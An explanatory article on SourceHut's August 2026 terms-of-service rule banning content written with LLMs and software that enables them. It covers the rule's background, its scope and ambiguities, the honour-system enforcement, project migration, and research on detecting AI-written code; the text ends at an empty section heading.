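# SourceHut's 2026 Terms of Service on Large Language Models

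## What is SourceHut, and how did it come to restrict AI?

SourceHut is a small commercial service in the Netherlands that stores the source code of software projects and provides tools for collaborating on it. On 27 August 2026 its founder, Drew DeVault, announced that SourceHut would prohibit content written with large language models (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude) and software that enables their use. The rule would apply to new projects from 10 September 2026. Codeberg, a similar nonprofit service, had announced its own limits five weeks earlier.

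### What a code host does

Source code is the text that programmers write and computers turn into running programs. Most projects track it with a version control program, usually git, which records every change with its author and date. A code host, or forge, keeps the shared copy of that record (the repository) on its servers, where other people can download the code and propose changes. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is the best-known example. Hosts usually also offer a bug tracker, where people report faults as "tickets", and a place to discuss the work. Many provide continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests the software on the host's computers after each change. CI catches mistakes early, and the host pays for the computing time.

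Much of the code on these services is open source, or free software, meaning its licence lets anyone use, study, change and share it. Some authors add a copyleft condition, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version of their program to pass on the same freedoms. A company can therefore build on the code but cannot distribute a closed version of it.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text and code that produces text or code in response to instructions. AI-assisted code is code written partly or wholly with such a tool, from a single function that a programmer requested and then rewrote to an entire program. In vibe coding, a person describes the software in plain language, the AI writes it, and the person reads little or none of the resulting code. SourceHut aimed several of its complaints at vibe coding, but its rule covers AI assistance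 of any degree.

### SourceHut as an organisation

DeVault opened SourceHut to the public in November 2018, after two years of private development. Three years later, it had 25,000 users, 5,000 projects and 3,000 mailing lists (SourceHut, 2021). The service is still labelled a "public alpha", meaning its developers consider it unfinished.

SourceHut's most unusual feature is its reliance on email. On GitHub, a contributor typically copies a project, uploads changes to the copy and opens a "pull request", a web page where the project's maintainers review the changes and accept or decline them. On SourceHut, the contributor makes the changes on their own computer, and git turns them into a patch, a short text listing the lines removed and added. The contributor then sends the patch to the project's mailing list with the command git send-email. Maintainers reply by email, the contributor revises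 the patch if asked, and a maintainer applies it to the repository. The contributor doesn't need a SourceHut account. Linux kernel developers have long worked this way. In *Why did I choose SourceHut?*, a SourceHut user called witcher recalls disliking pull requests for years before discovering that git had its own, older method. Because so much of a project's work happens in mailing lists and tickets, a rule about content on SourceHut applies to much more than source code.

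SourceHut publishes its own code under open-source licences, among them the AGPL, a copyleft licence that also binds anyone who runs a modified version as an online service. Other people can therefore run their own copies of SourceHut, and a project that disagrees with the company can export its data and move to one of them. On its homepage, SourceHut says it has no tracking or advertising and promises "No AI features whatsoever". Unlike that promise, which concerns the tools SourceHut provides, the August rule concerns the tools its users choose for themselves.

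Very few people run SourceHut. Three worked on it full time in 2022. One left in 2024, and that June SourceHut (2024) gave its headcount as two, with no plans to hire a replacement. The quarterly updates of 2026 list two names, Drew DeVault and Conrad Hoffmann, a developer who joined in 2022. All staff earn the same salary, which was €2,800 a month at the end of 2025. *Proposed price increases for SourceHut* (DeVault, 2025) describes this as below the market rate. Volunteers contribute features and keep the CI system's operating-system images up to date, but the staff do the daily work. *What's cooking on SourceHut?* (DeVault and Hoffmann, 2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the two reviewed code, supported users, did tax work and worked on a joint application for EU funding. In the same months they dealt with several waves of denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic meant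 to knock a site offline) and a campaign that created over 300 spam accounts in a single month.

SourceHut is funded mainly by its users. It offers three subscriptions, at €4, €8 and €12 a month, which differ only in price. Customers choose one based on their means and their use of the service, and SourceHut does not check their choice. Those who cannot afford the standard rates can pay less or apply for financial aid, which hundreds of people have received. Contributing to other people's projects is free, and during the alpha most services work without payment, although CI requires a subscription. These prices date from January 2026 and apply to new customers; existing subscribers could keep their old rates, which started at $2. Because the fee does not depend on usage, a project with enormous CI needs can pay the same as one with almost none.

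The most recent detailed figures are more than three years old. DeVault (2023), in *SourceHut's 2022 Financial report*, counted 35,877 registered users in March 2023 and reported that about 11% had paid accounts. He also gave a total of 5,651 paid accounts, which would be nearly 16%, but his breakdown of active subscriptions adds up to 3,885, which fits the 11% and is probably the better number. Subscriptions brought in $132,226.50 in 2022, before payment fees. Total revenue was $505,307, but nearly three quarters came from consulting, which DeVault expected to fall sharply the following year.

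DeVault based the company's financial planning on subscriptions alone. In early 2023 they brought in about $11,000 a month, which left a surplus of roughly $2,000 after salaries and running costs. At that level, losing a little under a fifth of subscription income would have eliminated the surplus, so a rule that drives away paying users is a real risk for a business this small. As of July 2026, SourceHut's list of posts included no newer financial report, although DeVault had said in May that he planned to write one. In December 2025 he still called the business profitable, but said its margins had shrunk because prices hadn't changed since 2018.

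### The 2025 statement on users' data

SourceHut's first dispute with AI companies was over crawlers, programs that download web pages in bulk, which were collecting LLM training data from its servers. In March 2025, DeVault (2025) complained in *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face* that fending them off took between 20% and 100% of his time in any given week. On 15 April, DeVault (2025) set out a general position in *You cannot have our user's data* on who may collect the code and discussions that SourceHut stores.

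Since 2018 the terms of service had allowed automated data collection for archives and open-access research, but not for recruiting, solicitation or profit. DeVault proposed more exact terms that would require crawler operators to obey robots.txt (a file that lists what crawlers may fetch from a site), identify themselves and limit their requests to a rate that did not slow the service for others. Operators could gather data for search engines, open-access research or archives, but not to train machine-learning models unless SourceHut's staff gave explicit permission. By the spring of 2026 SourceHut's terms of service contained nearly the same wording but did not mention permission.

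DeVault also objected to AI companies' scraping for reasons beyond the burden on the servers. Some people had told him that the traffic was manageable, that SourceHut needed better caching or a commercial protection service, or that it should offer AI companies a more efficient way to fetch the data. He replied that these suggestions wrongly assumed the companies had a right to the data. He argued that SourceHut makes public code available for people who use and contribute to open-source software, and that it looks after the code for its users but does not own it. He would therefore refuse to sell AI companies access. He also criticized GitHub, which stores other people's code and sells LLM products.

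Open-source licences allow anyone, including commercial companies, to use the code, as DeVault acknowledged. SourceHut can still restrict access to its servers, because a licence governs what people may do with a copy once they have it and does not oblige any particular server to supply millions of copies. A company that got the same program from another host could train on it without breaking SourceHut's terms, so the restriction protects SourceHut's machines better than it protects its users' code.

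Nothing in the 2025 statement touched users who wrote their own software with an LLM.

### Vim Classic

DeVault's objection to using AI to write software led him to start a project separate from SourceHut's business. He is a devoted user of Vim, a text editor that many programmers use all day. Other developers took over Vim after its creator, Bram Moolenaar, died in 2023. On 25 March 2026, DeVault (2026) wrote in *A eulogy for Vim* that both Vim and its offshoot Neovim now relied on LLMs in their development. He had therefore copied Vim's code to start a separate version, known as a fork, which he named Vim Classic.

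He said at that point that he wanted to keep his conscience clear, and most of his reasons were unrelated to text editors. He blamed the AI boom for higher energy prices in poor communities, pollution, harm to fresh water and wildlife, and dangerous working conditions in African cobalt mines. He also accused the industry of eliminating jobs, enriching a few people and helping fascism rise, and he predicted that the bursting of an AI bubble would ruin millions of the world's poor. He said little about the quality of AI-assisted code beyond calling it "slop".

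How much the original editors depended on AI is less certain than the post suggests. The Linux news site It's FOSS, in *Vim Classic is a Vim Fork for People Who Want Their Editor AI-Free*, found clear evidence for Neovim, which labels AI-assisted contributions and has accepted many of them. For Vim, DeVault pointed to a discussion in which community members suspected one contributor of using an LLM, but a Vim maintainer had already disputed this. Outsiders often cannot tell whether someone used an LLM to write code, and SourceHut would soon face the same problem with its own users.

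DeVault based the fork on an old release, Vim 8.2.0148, the last version before Vim added a large new scripting language that he did not have time to maintain. He had to add later security fixes one at a time. When he published the first release, he warned that some fixes might be missing and recommended the release only to early adopters.

In *Drew DeVault on an AI-free version of Vim*, an undated interview after that release, Polak asked whether the motive was practical or philosophical, and DeVault said it was both. His main practical concern was that maintainers who accept code from strangers need to know where it came from and who holds the copyright, which he considers impossible once an LLM is involved. He also mentioned careless AI-generated contributions and "deskilling", the loss of ability in people who rely on the tools. He thinks the hard part of programming has always been knowing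 what code to write, and that LLMs speed up an existing habit of reaching for quick answers. He spoke harshly of people who use AI, saying he had recently compared them, and those who defend them, to "good Germans".

SourceHut's August announcement is much milder in tone, and in it DeVault promised to act against anyone who shames or harasses users for having worked with AI. But the two texts share most of their arguments, including deskilling, climate damage, the effect on workers and the link to authoritarian politics. People who disagreed with DeVault about Vim in March could keep using it, whereas the condition in SourceHut's terms of service applies to everyone who hosts a project there, whether or not they share his reasons.

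### The decision of August 2026

The immediate prompt was a vote at Codeberg. On 23 July 2026, Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl (2026) reported in *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* that members of the association behind Codeberg had voted to prohibit vibe-coded projects. SourceHut competes with Codeberg in principle, but it had sponsored the association in 2022, and DeVault opened his announcement with a reference to Codeberg's. He added that SourceHut had been considering limits for some time. The Vim fork, four months before Codeberg's news, suggests that DeVault himself had been.

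In the week before 27 August, SourceHut asked its users on a public mailing list whether it should limit or prohibit LLMs and other generative AI. DeVault described the discussion as productive and civil, with thoughtful opinions for and against, and reported broad and strong support for restrictions. He did not say how many people took part or mention a poll, and he referred readers to the thread for the opponents' arguments rather than setting them out. The announcement concedes that LLMs find real bugs, including security bugs, that some programmers find them useful for reviewing code, and that many report good results when writing code with them. Opponents of restrictions might have raised these points, but DeVault did not say whether any of them came from the list.

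His summary is plausible, but it is weak evidence about SourceHut's users as a whole. People who join a week-long mailing list debate are likely to be a community's most engaged members. SourceHut also attracts people who already dislike the alternatives. witcher, for example, chose it after deciding to leave GitHub, and Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, was a factor in that decision. Strong support among such users would not be surprising, and it doesn't show how many others use LLMs in their work and kept quiet.

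SourceHut's staff, not its users, made the decision. DeVault wrote that they did so after the public discussion and further talks among themselves. If the headcount has not changed since 2024, the staff is two people. Codeberg's members, by contrast, voted on their restriction. SourceHut's terms allow the company to change them with at least two weeks' notice by email. It had used this power before, when DeVault (2022) announced a ban on blockchain projects in *SourceHut terms of service updates, cryptocurrency-related projects to be removed*.

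DeVault also explained why the staff took a position on AI but not on other political questions. A company policy on Palestine, he wrote, would cause controversy without helping anyone, because the staff don't know enough to shape one wisely. But AI directly affects software development and open source, where they do have expertise, and he thought that expertise obliged them to make a judgment. His grounds included CI costs, outages, the treatment of open-source licences, and AI's effects on the climate, labour, political power and the health of people who use chatbots. He described the rationale as "more about politics and ethics than anything else".

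SourceHut announced the new terms on 27 August, less than two weeks after the discussion began. They were to take effect on 10 September, which gave users exactly the two weeks' notice that the terms require. Not every user noticed in time. In *Goodbye SourceHut*, Tim Hårek, who had recommended the service for years, describes learning of the new position some weeks after the announcement, while catching up on a backlog of news feeds. Hårek used LLMs for routine project work, proofreading and planning migrations, and had no intention of stopping. Some of that use would have remained acceptable under the new terms, but Hårek decided to leave rather than wonder with every upload whether it was allowed.

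## What do the new terms forbid, and what do they still allow?

In August, SourceHut announced an addition to the types of content that its terms of service forbid users to put on the service: "original content written with or which facilitates the use of LLMs" or of "other generative AI technologies". This is the rule that led Hårek to leave. DeVault wrote that the wording deliberately leaves room for interpretation, and he explained how the staff intend to interpret it.

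The AI entry joins five prohibitions that were already in SourceHut's terms in February 2026: explicit sexual content, most malware, anything that uses the platform to deliver or activate malware, material that infringes someone else's copyright, patent or trademark, and content related to cryptocurrency or blockchain. The text in force may differ slightly from the text announced, as it did with the crawler clause that DeVault (2025) proposed.

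The terms define "content" as anything SourceHut's services display, including text, source code, images and data. Commit messages (the notes programmers attach to each change), wiki pages and one-line bug reports all count. Neither the February terms nor the announcement exempts private repositories.

### Two prohibitions in one line

The entry separately prohibits uploading content made with an LLM and uploading software that lets people use one. A calendar program written with an LLM therefore breaks the rule even if it has no AI features, and so does an LLM chatbot coded entirely by hand.

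SourceHut explained that the rule applies to emails, tickets, assets and source code, among other things, and that users may not have generative AI make any of these or even "assist with" making them. Assets are the images, icons, sounds and similar files that come with a program, so the rule also covers picture and music generators.

The words "assist with" mean that SourceHut's rule sets no minimum amount of AI use, so a single function that an AI autocomplete tool inserted breaks it just as an entire vibe-coded program does. Codeberg excludes projects that are largely written with generative AI, as the programmer Armin Ronacher put it in *Codeberg Divides* (2026), so someone has to judge how much of a project came from a model, which SourceHut's rule doesn't require.

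The terms already let automated processes use an account if a human registered it, and held the account's owner responsible for everything done with it. This provision now matters for coding agents, which are LLM-based programs that edit files, run tests and submit changes over many steps by themselves. A script can still post build results. A coding agent could in principle use an account too, but any code or email it wrote there would be prohibited content.

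### What people may do in private

SourceHut discourages other uses of AI but does not prohibit them. A user may privately have an LLM review their work, answer questions or look for security holes, and then write the code themselves. The rule applies once a model has helped compose something that ends up on SourceHut, which DeVault called "co-authoring".

Suppose a programmer asks a model why a program crashes, learns that it reads past the end of a list, and adds a check. The rule allows this. But models usually supply corrected code along with the explanation, and if the programmer pastes that code into the program, the fix is AI-assisted and breaks the rule. SourceHut has not addressed the case where the programmer reads the corrected code and then types something nearly identical from memory. There is often only one sensible way to write a small fix, so the permitted and prohibited versions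 can be identical.

DeVault's programming language, Hare, has a stricter policy. Under Hare's *LLM usage policy*, contributors should not use an LLM to help write security vulnerability analysis or bug reports, among other things. The policy also warns people who use AI elsewhere not to expect a warm welcome, whereas SourceHut promised to act against harassment of them.

Unlike SourceHut's announcement, the Hare policy also addresses the use of LLMs to translate messages or correct English. Hare's community asks people to write in imperfect English or in their own language instead, and promises to read their contributions generously. SourceHut's terms seem to prohibit emails translated by an LLM, since the tool helped produce them. But the staff might well decide to allow them, because the person who wrote the original message did all the thinking.

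Dictation raises a similar difficulty. Some programmers cannot type for long, so they speak their code or emails instead. The words are their own, but the speech-recognition software may rely on a model closely related to an LLM. Neither the entry nor the explanation defines "generative AI", so it is unclear whether such software counts. Older programming aids such as compilers, templates and conventional autocomplete are clearer cases. They also produce code automatically, but they follow fixed rules and nobody would ordinarily call them generative AI.

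### Software that enables AI

Read literally, "facilitates the use of" could cover a great deal of ordinary software, including the web browsers people use to reach chatbots and the graphics drivers that help run models. In its explanation, SourceHut said more narrowly that it did not welcome software that "contains generative AI features or directly enables the use of generative AI". Browsers and drivers are presumably allowed because they don't enable it directly. On this reading, a text editor that accepts plugins would also be allowed, but a plugin that sends the user's text to an LLM would not.

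The word "contains" is harder to limit. An email program with hundreds of functions contains a generative AI feature if one optional button summarises long messages with an LLM, even if the button is off by default and most people never use it. SourceHut set no threshold for how prominent a feature must be, or for how much of a program an LLM may write. A developer who wanted to stay on SourceHut could remove the button or move it into a separate plugin hosted elsewhere.

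The entry also applies to "content", whereas the explanation mentions only software. Only the entry covers a tutorial on running a language model at home, or the instruction files that many projects now keep in their repositories to show coding agents how to build and test the code, because these help people use LLMs but are not software. The entry is the binding text, so a cautious user would leave such files out.

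Software can deal with AI without facilitating it. DeVault wrote in 2025 that SourceHut had installed Anubis, a program that protects websites from aggressive crawlers, and a tool of that kind does not help anyone use an LLM. It is less clear whether the terms allow research software. A program that measures how often language models invent facts has to run the models, and the terms do not distinguish between tools written by critics of LLMs and tools written by vendors.

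### "Original" content and the Linux example

SourceHut chose the word "original" so that users could still host mirrors, which are copies of projects mainly hosted elsewhere. Many large projects accept AI-assisted code, and copies would include it, so without that word the rule would have kept a good deal of widely used open-source software off SourceHut. Mirroring was already an established use of the service. In 2022 DeVault had revised the terms to clarify which rights SourceHut receives when someone mirrors a project without owning its copyright.

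DeVault's example was the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* allows people to submit AI-assisted patches if a human reviews the code and takes full responsibility for it. SourceHut users may still mirror the kernel. A kernel developer may also keep a personal "tree", a working copy for preparing patches before submitting them. The tree will contain other people's AI-assisted code, which the rule doesn't cover. The developer's own patches are new, so they presumably have to comply.

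The Linux kernel is divided into subsystems, such as networking or the drivers for a type of device. Each subsystem's maintainers collect patches in their own copy of the code, called a tree, and pass them up to Linus Torvalds, the project's founder, to include in the main version. They also regularly merge changes from the main version into their tree. A subsystem may host its tree and mailing lists on SourceHut if its maintainers follow an AI policy in line with SourceHut's. SourceHut said these maintainers need not worry about AI-assisted code in the rest of Linux.

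A kernel subsystem can qualify if its policy is compatible with SourceHut's, even if its reasons differ, and drivers/staging comes close. This part of the kernel holds unpolished drivers, where newcomers practise on simple clean-up tasks. Its maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, posting as gregkh (2026), announced that he would not accept patches that an LLM generated or assisted with, except for security fixes that the sender has tested on the relevant hardware. His reason was that newcomers learn nothing if a model does the exercise. He does not oppose AI in general, and It's FOSS reported in *While Torvalds Makes Peace With AI in Linux* that he had found real kernel bugs with an AI-assisted testing tool. His exception is the only obvious conflict with SourceHut's rule, which lets people use an LLM to find a security hole but not to write the fix. SourceHut's staff would have to decide whether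 a policy with that exception is still compatible with theirs.

The main Linux project could not use SourceHut as its upstream, the place that hosts the original project and receives new work, even though SourceHut's email-based tools would suit it well. Every AI-assisted patch that the kernel's policy permits would then be original content on SourceHut and breach the terms. The conflict would persist, because Torvalds has told critics that Linux "is not one of those anti-AI projects", as It's FOSS reported.

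In these examples, "original" refers to where a piece of work is based. SourceHut used the word differently when describing private use: people who consult an LLM must then "write original code", meaning code they compose themselves. The terms already defined "your content" as whatever a user created or owns, but using that phrase here would have excluded most patches in a big project, because they come from other people and the person who hosts the project neither created nor owns them.

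The rule depends on where a project has its home, which leaves another gap. A developer could write a program with an LLM, declare a GitHub repository its home and upload a "mirror" to SourceHut. DeVault spoke of mirrors of "major codebases", which suggests that the staff would not accept this. But a user who mirrors a stranger's small, AI-assisted library is doing much the same thing as one who mirrors Linux, and size alone seems a poor reason to treat them differently.

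Copied code within a project raises the same issue. Programmers often copy someone else's library into their own repository so that the program always builds with the same version. If the library's authors used AI, the copy resembles a small mirror. A fork also inherits code that its new maintainer did not write. DeVault lets existing projects keep AI-assisted code from before the change if their future development complies, which supports a lenient reading in both cases.

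### Nine cases

SourceHut has explicitly settled only a few cases. The rest depend on how one reads the terms, and the staff could disagree with that reading.

| Case | Does the rule permit it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A user mirrors Linux, including its AI-assisted code | Yes | SourceHut decided |
| The main Linux project moves its development to SourceHut | No | SourceHut decided |
| A programmer privately finds a security bug with an LLM and writes the fix by hand | Yes, though SourceHut discourages using the LLM | SourceHut decided |
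| A program's logo comes from an image generator | No | Reading: a logo is an asset |
| A hand-written editor plugin connects to a model on the user's own computer | No | Reading: the plugin directly enables generative AI |
| A developer has an LLM proofread documentation | Only if the developer makes the corrections | Reading: reviewing is allowed, co-authoring is not |
| An outsider sends in a ticket that an LLM wrote | No, but the project's own duty is unclear | Reading: the rule names tickets but not who must act |
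| A developer forks an AI-assisted program and continues it by hand | Probably | Reading: the inherited code is not original |
| A user mirrors someone else's program for running LLMs | Unclear | Reading: the entry and the explanation conflict |

Hårek used LLMs for proofreading, among other things, and proofreading can mean either reviewing text or helping to write it. If the model lists the spelling mistakes and the author corrects them, it has only reviewed the text. If the author asks for a corrected version and pastes it in, the model has helped write the final text, even if it changed only two commas in a thousand words. The resulting documentation may be identical in both cases. Grammar checkers that suggest corrections for the author to accept with a click fall somewhere between the two.

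SourceHut has not told maintainers whether to close an outsider's LLM-written ticket, delete it or ask for a report in the sender's own words. People can use SourceHut's bug trackers by email without an account, so the sender may never have seen the terms. The rule still applies to them, because SourceHut defines a user as anyone who accesses the services. A maintainer who confirms the bug and writes the fix by hand is doing something very close to what SourceHut explicitly allows.

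The entry's grammar makes it unclear whether SourceHut allows mirrors of LLM programs. The word "original" comes before both prohibitions, so a copy of someone else's AI software should be as acceptable as a copy of Linux. But SourceHut's explanation of the second prohibition makes no exception for mirrors. The staff probably chose the word with AI-assisted code in mind, and given their objections to the technology, they would have little reason to welcome mirrors of the tools.

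### Where the rule and its reasons part ways

The rule treats a plugin for an open-weight model exactly like a plugin for a commercial chatbot. One of SourceHut's complaints is that LLMs are proprietary products that private corporations own and control, and that they give little back to open source. That description does not fit every model. The developers of an open-weight model publish its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. The developers cannot charge for each use or take back copies that people already have.

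Some of the announcement's objections also apply to open-weight models, so someone who accepts them has grounds to refuse an exception. Companies that release these models also train them on other people's code, and the training uses electricity. A programmer who stops solving problems unaided may lose the skill no matter who owns the model. Without an exception, though, the complaint about ownership does not affect which software SourceHut prohibits, and a developer who switched from a commercial model to an open-weight one to meet that complaint would gain nothing under the rule.

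The permission for private use is consistent with DeVault's concession that LLMs find real bugs, but it fits less well with the climate argument, which SourceHut called its biggest concern. A programmer who has a model review every change all day may well use more electricity than one who asks it to write a single function, yet only the single function breaks the rule. The concern about deskilling raises the same problem, because asking a model a question can replace thought as easily as having it write the code.

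The operating costs DeVault described also explain only part of the rule. He blamed vibe-coded projects for wasting CI time and producing oversized codebases, but the terms also prohibit AI-drafted emails, which cost SourceHut almost nothing. They still allow a mirror of Linux, one of the larger repositories a user could upload.

Another aim in the announcement explains the boundary better than the climate argument does, though DeVault did not give it as the reason for allowing private use. SourceHut wanted to state its position clearly and to offer a place to work for people who share its concerns. Those people read the code, tickets and emails on the site, but they never see what a contributor asked a chatbot beforehand. A project host also has little way of knowing what its users do on their own computers.

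### Exceptions

SourceHut's staff will judge each possible violation individually and are open to making exceptions, but the announcement gives no criteria for them. DeVault was more specific about the cryptocurrency ban in 2022, when he invited users to ask for permission, or to appeal a removal, if they believed their project was free of the fraud, waste and other social harms behind the ban. He also allowed projects that merely asked for cryptocurrency donations, though he strongly discouraged the practice, and he now treats private use of LLMs in much the same way.

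An equivalent test for AI would be harder to write. A cryptocurrency project could try to show that it defrauded nobody and wasted little energy, but a developer who uses an LLM has little control over how a company trained it or how much power that took. SourceHut seems more likely to make exceptions where the use is marginal or serves a purpose it respects, such as a translated email, dictated code or a tool for studying the failings of language models. The terms don't guarantee any of these exceptions, and anyone who misleads the staff about AI use risks losing their account, so it is safer to ask before uploading.

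## How are the terms enforced, and what happens to existing projects?

SourceHut relies on users to follow the AI rule and to be honest about whether they do. In the August announcement, SourceHut said it would not use automated tools to detect AI or go out of its way to look for hidden use. But if staff discover that a user has misled them, they will suspend the account. Projects that already contain AI-assisted code may stay if their future work complies. Projects that intend to keep using AI must leave, but SourceHut has not set a deadline.

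### An honour system

DeVault compared this approach to SourceHut's financial aid, which the staff award almost every day without asking for evidence of need. The January price increase did not apply to existing subscribers, but some asked for a way to pay the higher rate anyway, and SourceHut added a button for it (SourceHut, 2026).

It is harder to be honest about AI use than about income when applying for aid. Applicants know their own income, and if they lie, SourceHut loses a few euros a month. A maintainer often doesn't know whether a stranger who sent in a patch used an LLM, so even an honest maintainer can't vouch for everything in a project. Other users can also read the code and emails and suspect that an LLM wrote them, but they never see applications for aid.

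SourceHut's announcement says it may suspend users who lie about AI use or mislead the staff, not everyone who breaks the rule. Someone who pasted in a model's suggestion without realising that the rule covered it should get the case-by-case treatment SourceHut promised. Hare's policy similarly makes "knowingly" using generative AI a cause for exclusion. SourceHut has not said whether silence counts as misleading the staff. A user who keeps using an LLM without mentioning it has not lied, but the staff could reasonably feel deceived.

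The staff have more power than they say they will use. As of spring 2026, SourceHut's *Terms of service* let the company disable any account without notice, temporarily or permanently, for any reason. They contained no appeal procedure or standard of proof. DeVault promised patience in a blog post, but a wrongly suspected user would still depend on the staff's willingness to listen.

### Projects that already use AI

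An existing project with AI-assisted code may stay on SourceHut if it adopts policies for future development that are consistent with the new terms. SourceHut will not enforce the rule retroactively, so nobody has to find and replace the old code. Finding it would often be impossible, because git records who committed a line but not whether a model suggested it.

SourceHut has not said what form these policies must take. A programmer working alone could presumably just stop using AI, while a project with outside contributors would probably need to add a sentence to its contribution guide.

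The announcement gives a starting date only for new projects, so the date for existing projects is also a little unclear. A cautious maintainer would treat 10 September as the starting date for both.

A project that will continue to use AI must leave SourceHut at its "earliest convenience". SourceHut expects it to have a workable migration plan as soon as possible, and offers help to anyone who needs advice or more time. A maintainer who tells the staff that the move will take until spring is therefore doing what they asked. Staying for a year without telling them probably doesn't meet the request, but the announcement doesn't say when the staff would step in.

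DeVault has promised to act against people who shame or harass others over past AI use. This supports the transition because maintainers have little reason to admit that they used AI if other users will attack them for it. The terms already prohibited harassment, so the promise mainly tells users how the staff will apply an existing rule.

### Moving a project elsewhere

A project that leaves can run its own copy of SourceHut or join a community that already does, which preserves the email-based workflow and nearly all the data. DeVault also recommended Forgejo, another open-source forge, as easier to install, and linked to a list of public Forgejo sites. Codeberg, which runs on Forgejo, has its own limits on AI, so a project should check a site's terms before moving there. For people who want to keep their mailing lists, he suggested GNU Mailman. He mentioned GitHub too, although he has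 often criticised it, because projects that support AI use may like its many AI features.

The main tool for leaving is hut, a command-line program that open-source contributors maintain. According to Arch Linux's *hut(1)* manual page, "hut export" downloads all of a user's data by default, or only the services, repositories or bug trackers the user names. A matching import command can load the data into another SourceHut site. Another command saves a mailing list's archive as an mbox file, a common format for stored email. The release notes Debian keeps for hut show that version 0.4.0 added bug tracker export and that a later version added the import command, so anyone with an old copy should update it first.

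Source code is the easiest part to move, because a full copy of a git repository includes its history. SourceHut expects other platforms to accept only some of a project's data, such as git repositories for Forgejo and mailing list archives for GNU Mailman. It names no outside service that can import tickets, so a project moving to Forgejo might have to convert its tickets itself or keep them as an archive. The project would also need to adapt its CI instructions, which are written for SourceHut's build system, and tell contributors the new mailing list address.

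Leaving SourceHut could be harder after a suspension. Users can request an archive of their content by email, which SourceHut may take up to two weeks to prepare, but the terms don't specify whether suspended users can still do this. Anyone who expects a dispute would be safer running the export first.

### Looking for traces of AI

SourceHut could enforce the rule more strictly, most easily by searching for marks that coding agents leave. Claude Code, for example, can add a line to a commit message that names Claude as co-author, and many projects contain instruction files for agents. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for such files and messages, and for the names of known agents and bots. It found 886,122 commits by Claude Code in 17,295 projects.

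Most matches from a search of this kind are genuine. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agents on GitHub, reports a manual check of 404 flagged files, of which 370 were genuine and 15 were borderline. But even a genuine match doesn't prove a breach of SourceHut's terms, because it may come from a mirror or from work done before the rule existed.

Users can also remove the marks. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text and that Cursor, another AI coding tool, lets them turn it off. If SourceHut suspended people because of these marks, it would mostly catch those who had been open about their tools, and everyone else would learn to remove them. Searching for the marks would be more useful for sending reminders, but SourceHut's promise not to deploy automated detection seems to rule out even that.

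### Judging the code itself

The alternative is a detector that estimates from the content whether a model wrote it. Horikawa and colleagues tested this on commits from 1,226 GitHub repositories. They used the signatures of five coding agents to label the agents' commits, removed the signatures, and trained detectors to tell these commits from human ones. They then tested the detectors on repositories that were not in the training data.

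The best detector had an AUC of 0.859, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen agent commit higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would get 1. Agents had written only 5.9% of the commits in the test. The detector caught 49.7% of these, and only 33.2% of the commits it flagged were written by agents. In 100,000 commits, it would make about 2,900 correct flags and 5,900 false ones. The false flags would be about 6% of the 94,100 human commits.

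The real false-positive rate may be somewhat lower. The researchers counted a commit as human if it carried no recognised sign of AI, but some of those commits probably came from people who had used AI and removed the signature. Where the detector correctly flagged such commits, they were counted as false positives.

A larger problem for SourceHut is that the detector relied mostly on the length of the commit message. A typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a human one. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size, the best detector's AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.860 to 0.600. A dishonest user could evade detection by writing shorter messages, and a programmer who explains every change would be mistaken for an LLM. This mistake may be especially likely on SourceHut, because reviewers on a mailing list rely on the commit message to explain the change.

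The detector must also be trained on output from the tools it is meant to detect. When the researchers left Claude Code out of the training data, the detector's AUC for Claude Code was 0.524, barely better than guessing. On a smaller sample, an LLM, gpt-6-sol, did about as well as their trained detectors, but SourceHut is unlikely to use an LLM to enforce its ban.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, got better results with whole files. They counted a file as "AI-involved" if a model had written or substantially changed any part of it, which is close to SourceHut's rule. Their detector uses two versions of a small language model, one trained on machine-written code and the other on human code. For each token (a word, symbol or fragment of one), it calculates how likely each version considers that token to come next:

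score = log(probability under the AI version) − log(probability under the human version)

A positive score means the token looks more like machine-written code. The detector combines the scores across a file, and another component can look for suspicious blocks of lines. When set to flag 1% of human-written files, the best version caught 48.4% of AI-involved files on average. It flagged fewer than 1% of 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, when AI assistance was still rare.

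These results are still too weak a basis for deciding who loses an account. The AUC was 0.853 overall but 0.749 for files that mixed human and AI code, which are common when a programmer uses AI for part of the work. A simpler version of the detector caught 47.1% of AI files, but only 21.4% after comments were removed from the code. The false alarm rate was also much higher for smaller pieces of code, at about 9% to 10% for blocks and 17% for single lines. Staff who used the detector to show a user which lines a model had written would often be pointing at human work. Xu and colleagues describe their figures as an upper bound rather than an estimate of performance in real use.

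Detectors also make errors on unfamiliar code. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) contains two million code samples, including AI code from 77 models. The researchers trained detectors on three programming languages and tested them on a wider range of languages and types of software, and all of them scored below random guessing. In a separate test, detectors had to sort code into human, AI, hybrid and deliberately disguised. The best one recognised 76.7% of human code and put the rest in categories involving AI.

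That detector also labelled 58.1% of hybrid code as entirely AI-generated. This would be a serious mistake at Codeberg, where the amount of AI use matters, but not at SourceHut. SourceHut has more reason to worry about the human-written code that every detector misclassified. Orel and colleagues found no signs of AI style in this code and concluded that it differed from the human code in the training data. SourceHut's home page invites visitors to discover esoteric programming languages for music and projects related to Plan 9, an experimental operating system from Bell Labs. Detectors' training data probably includes very little code like that.

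Editing makes detection even less reliable. *Droid* (2025), an earlier collection of code samples and detectors, reports that most existing detectors struggled with code that a model had refined and were almost useless against AI code made to look human. The mixed files in the tests by Xu and Orel were mostly human code that models had completed or rewritten. A SourceHut user trying to hide AI use would more likely edit a model's output by hand.

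The rule also covers tickets and emails, and detectors for ordinary prose have similar problems. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compares 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing. The detectors' false-positive rates on the same human-written texts varied widely, and editing raised some detectors' scores but lowered others'. If someone who writes English as a second language asks a friend to correct an email, the corrections could make it look more or less machine-written, depending on which detector the staff chose.

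### How many honest projects would a detector flag?

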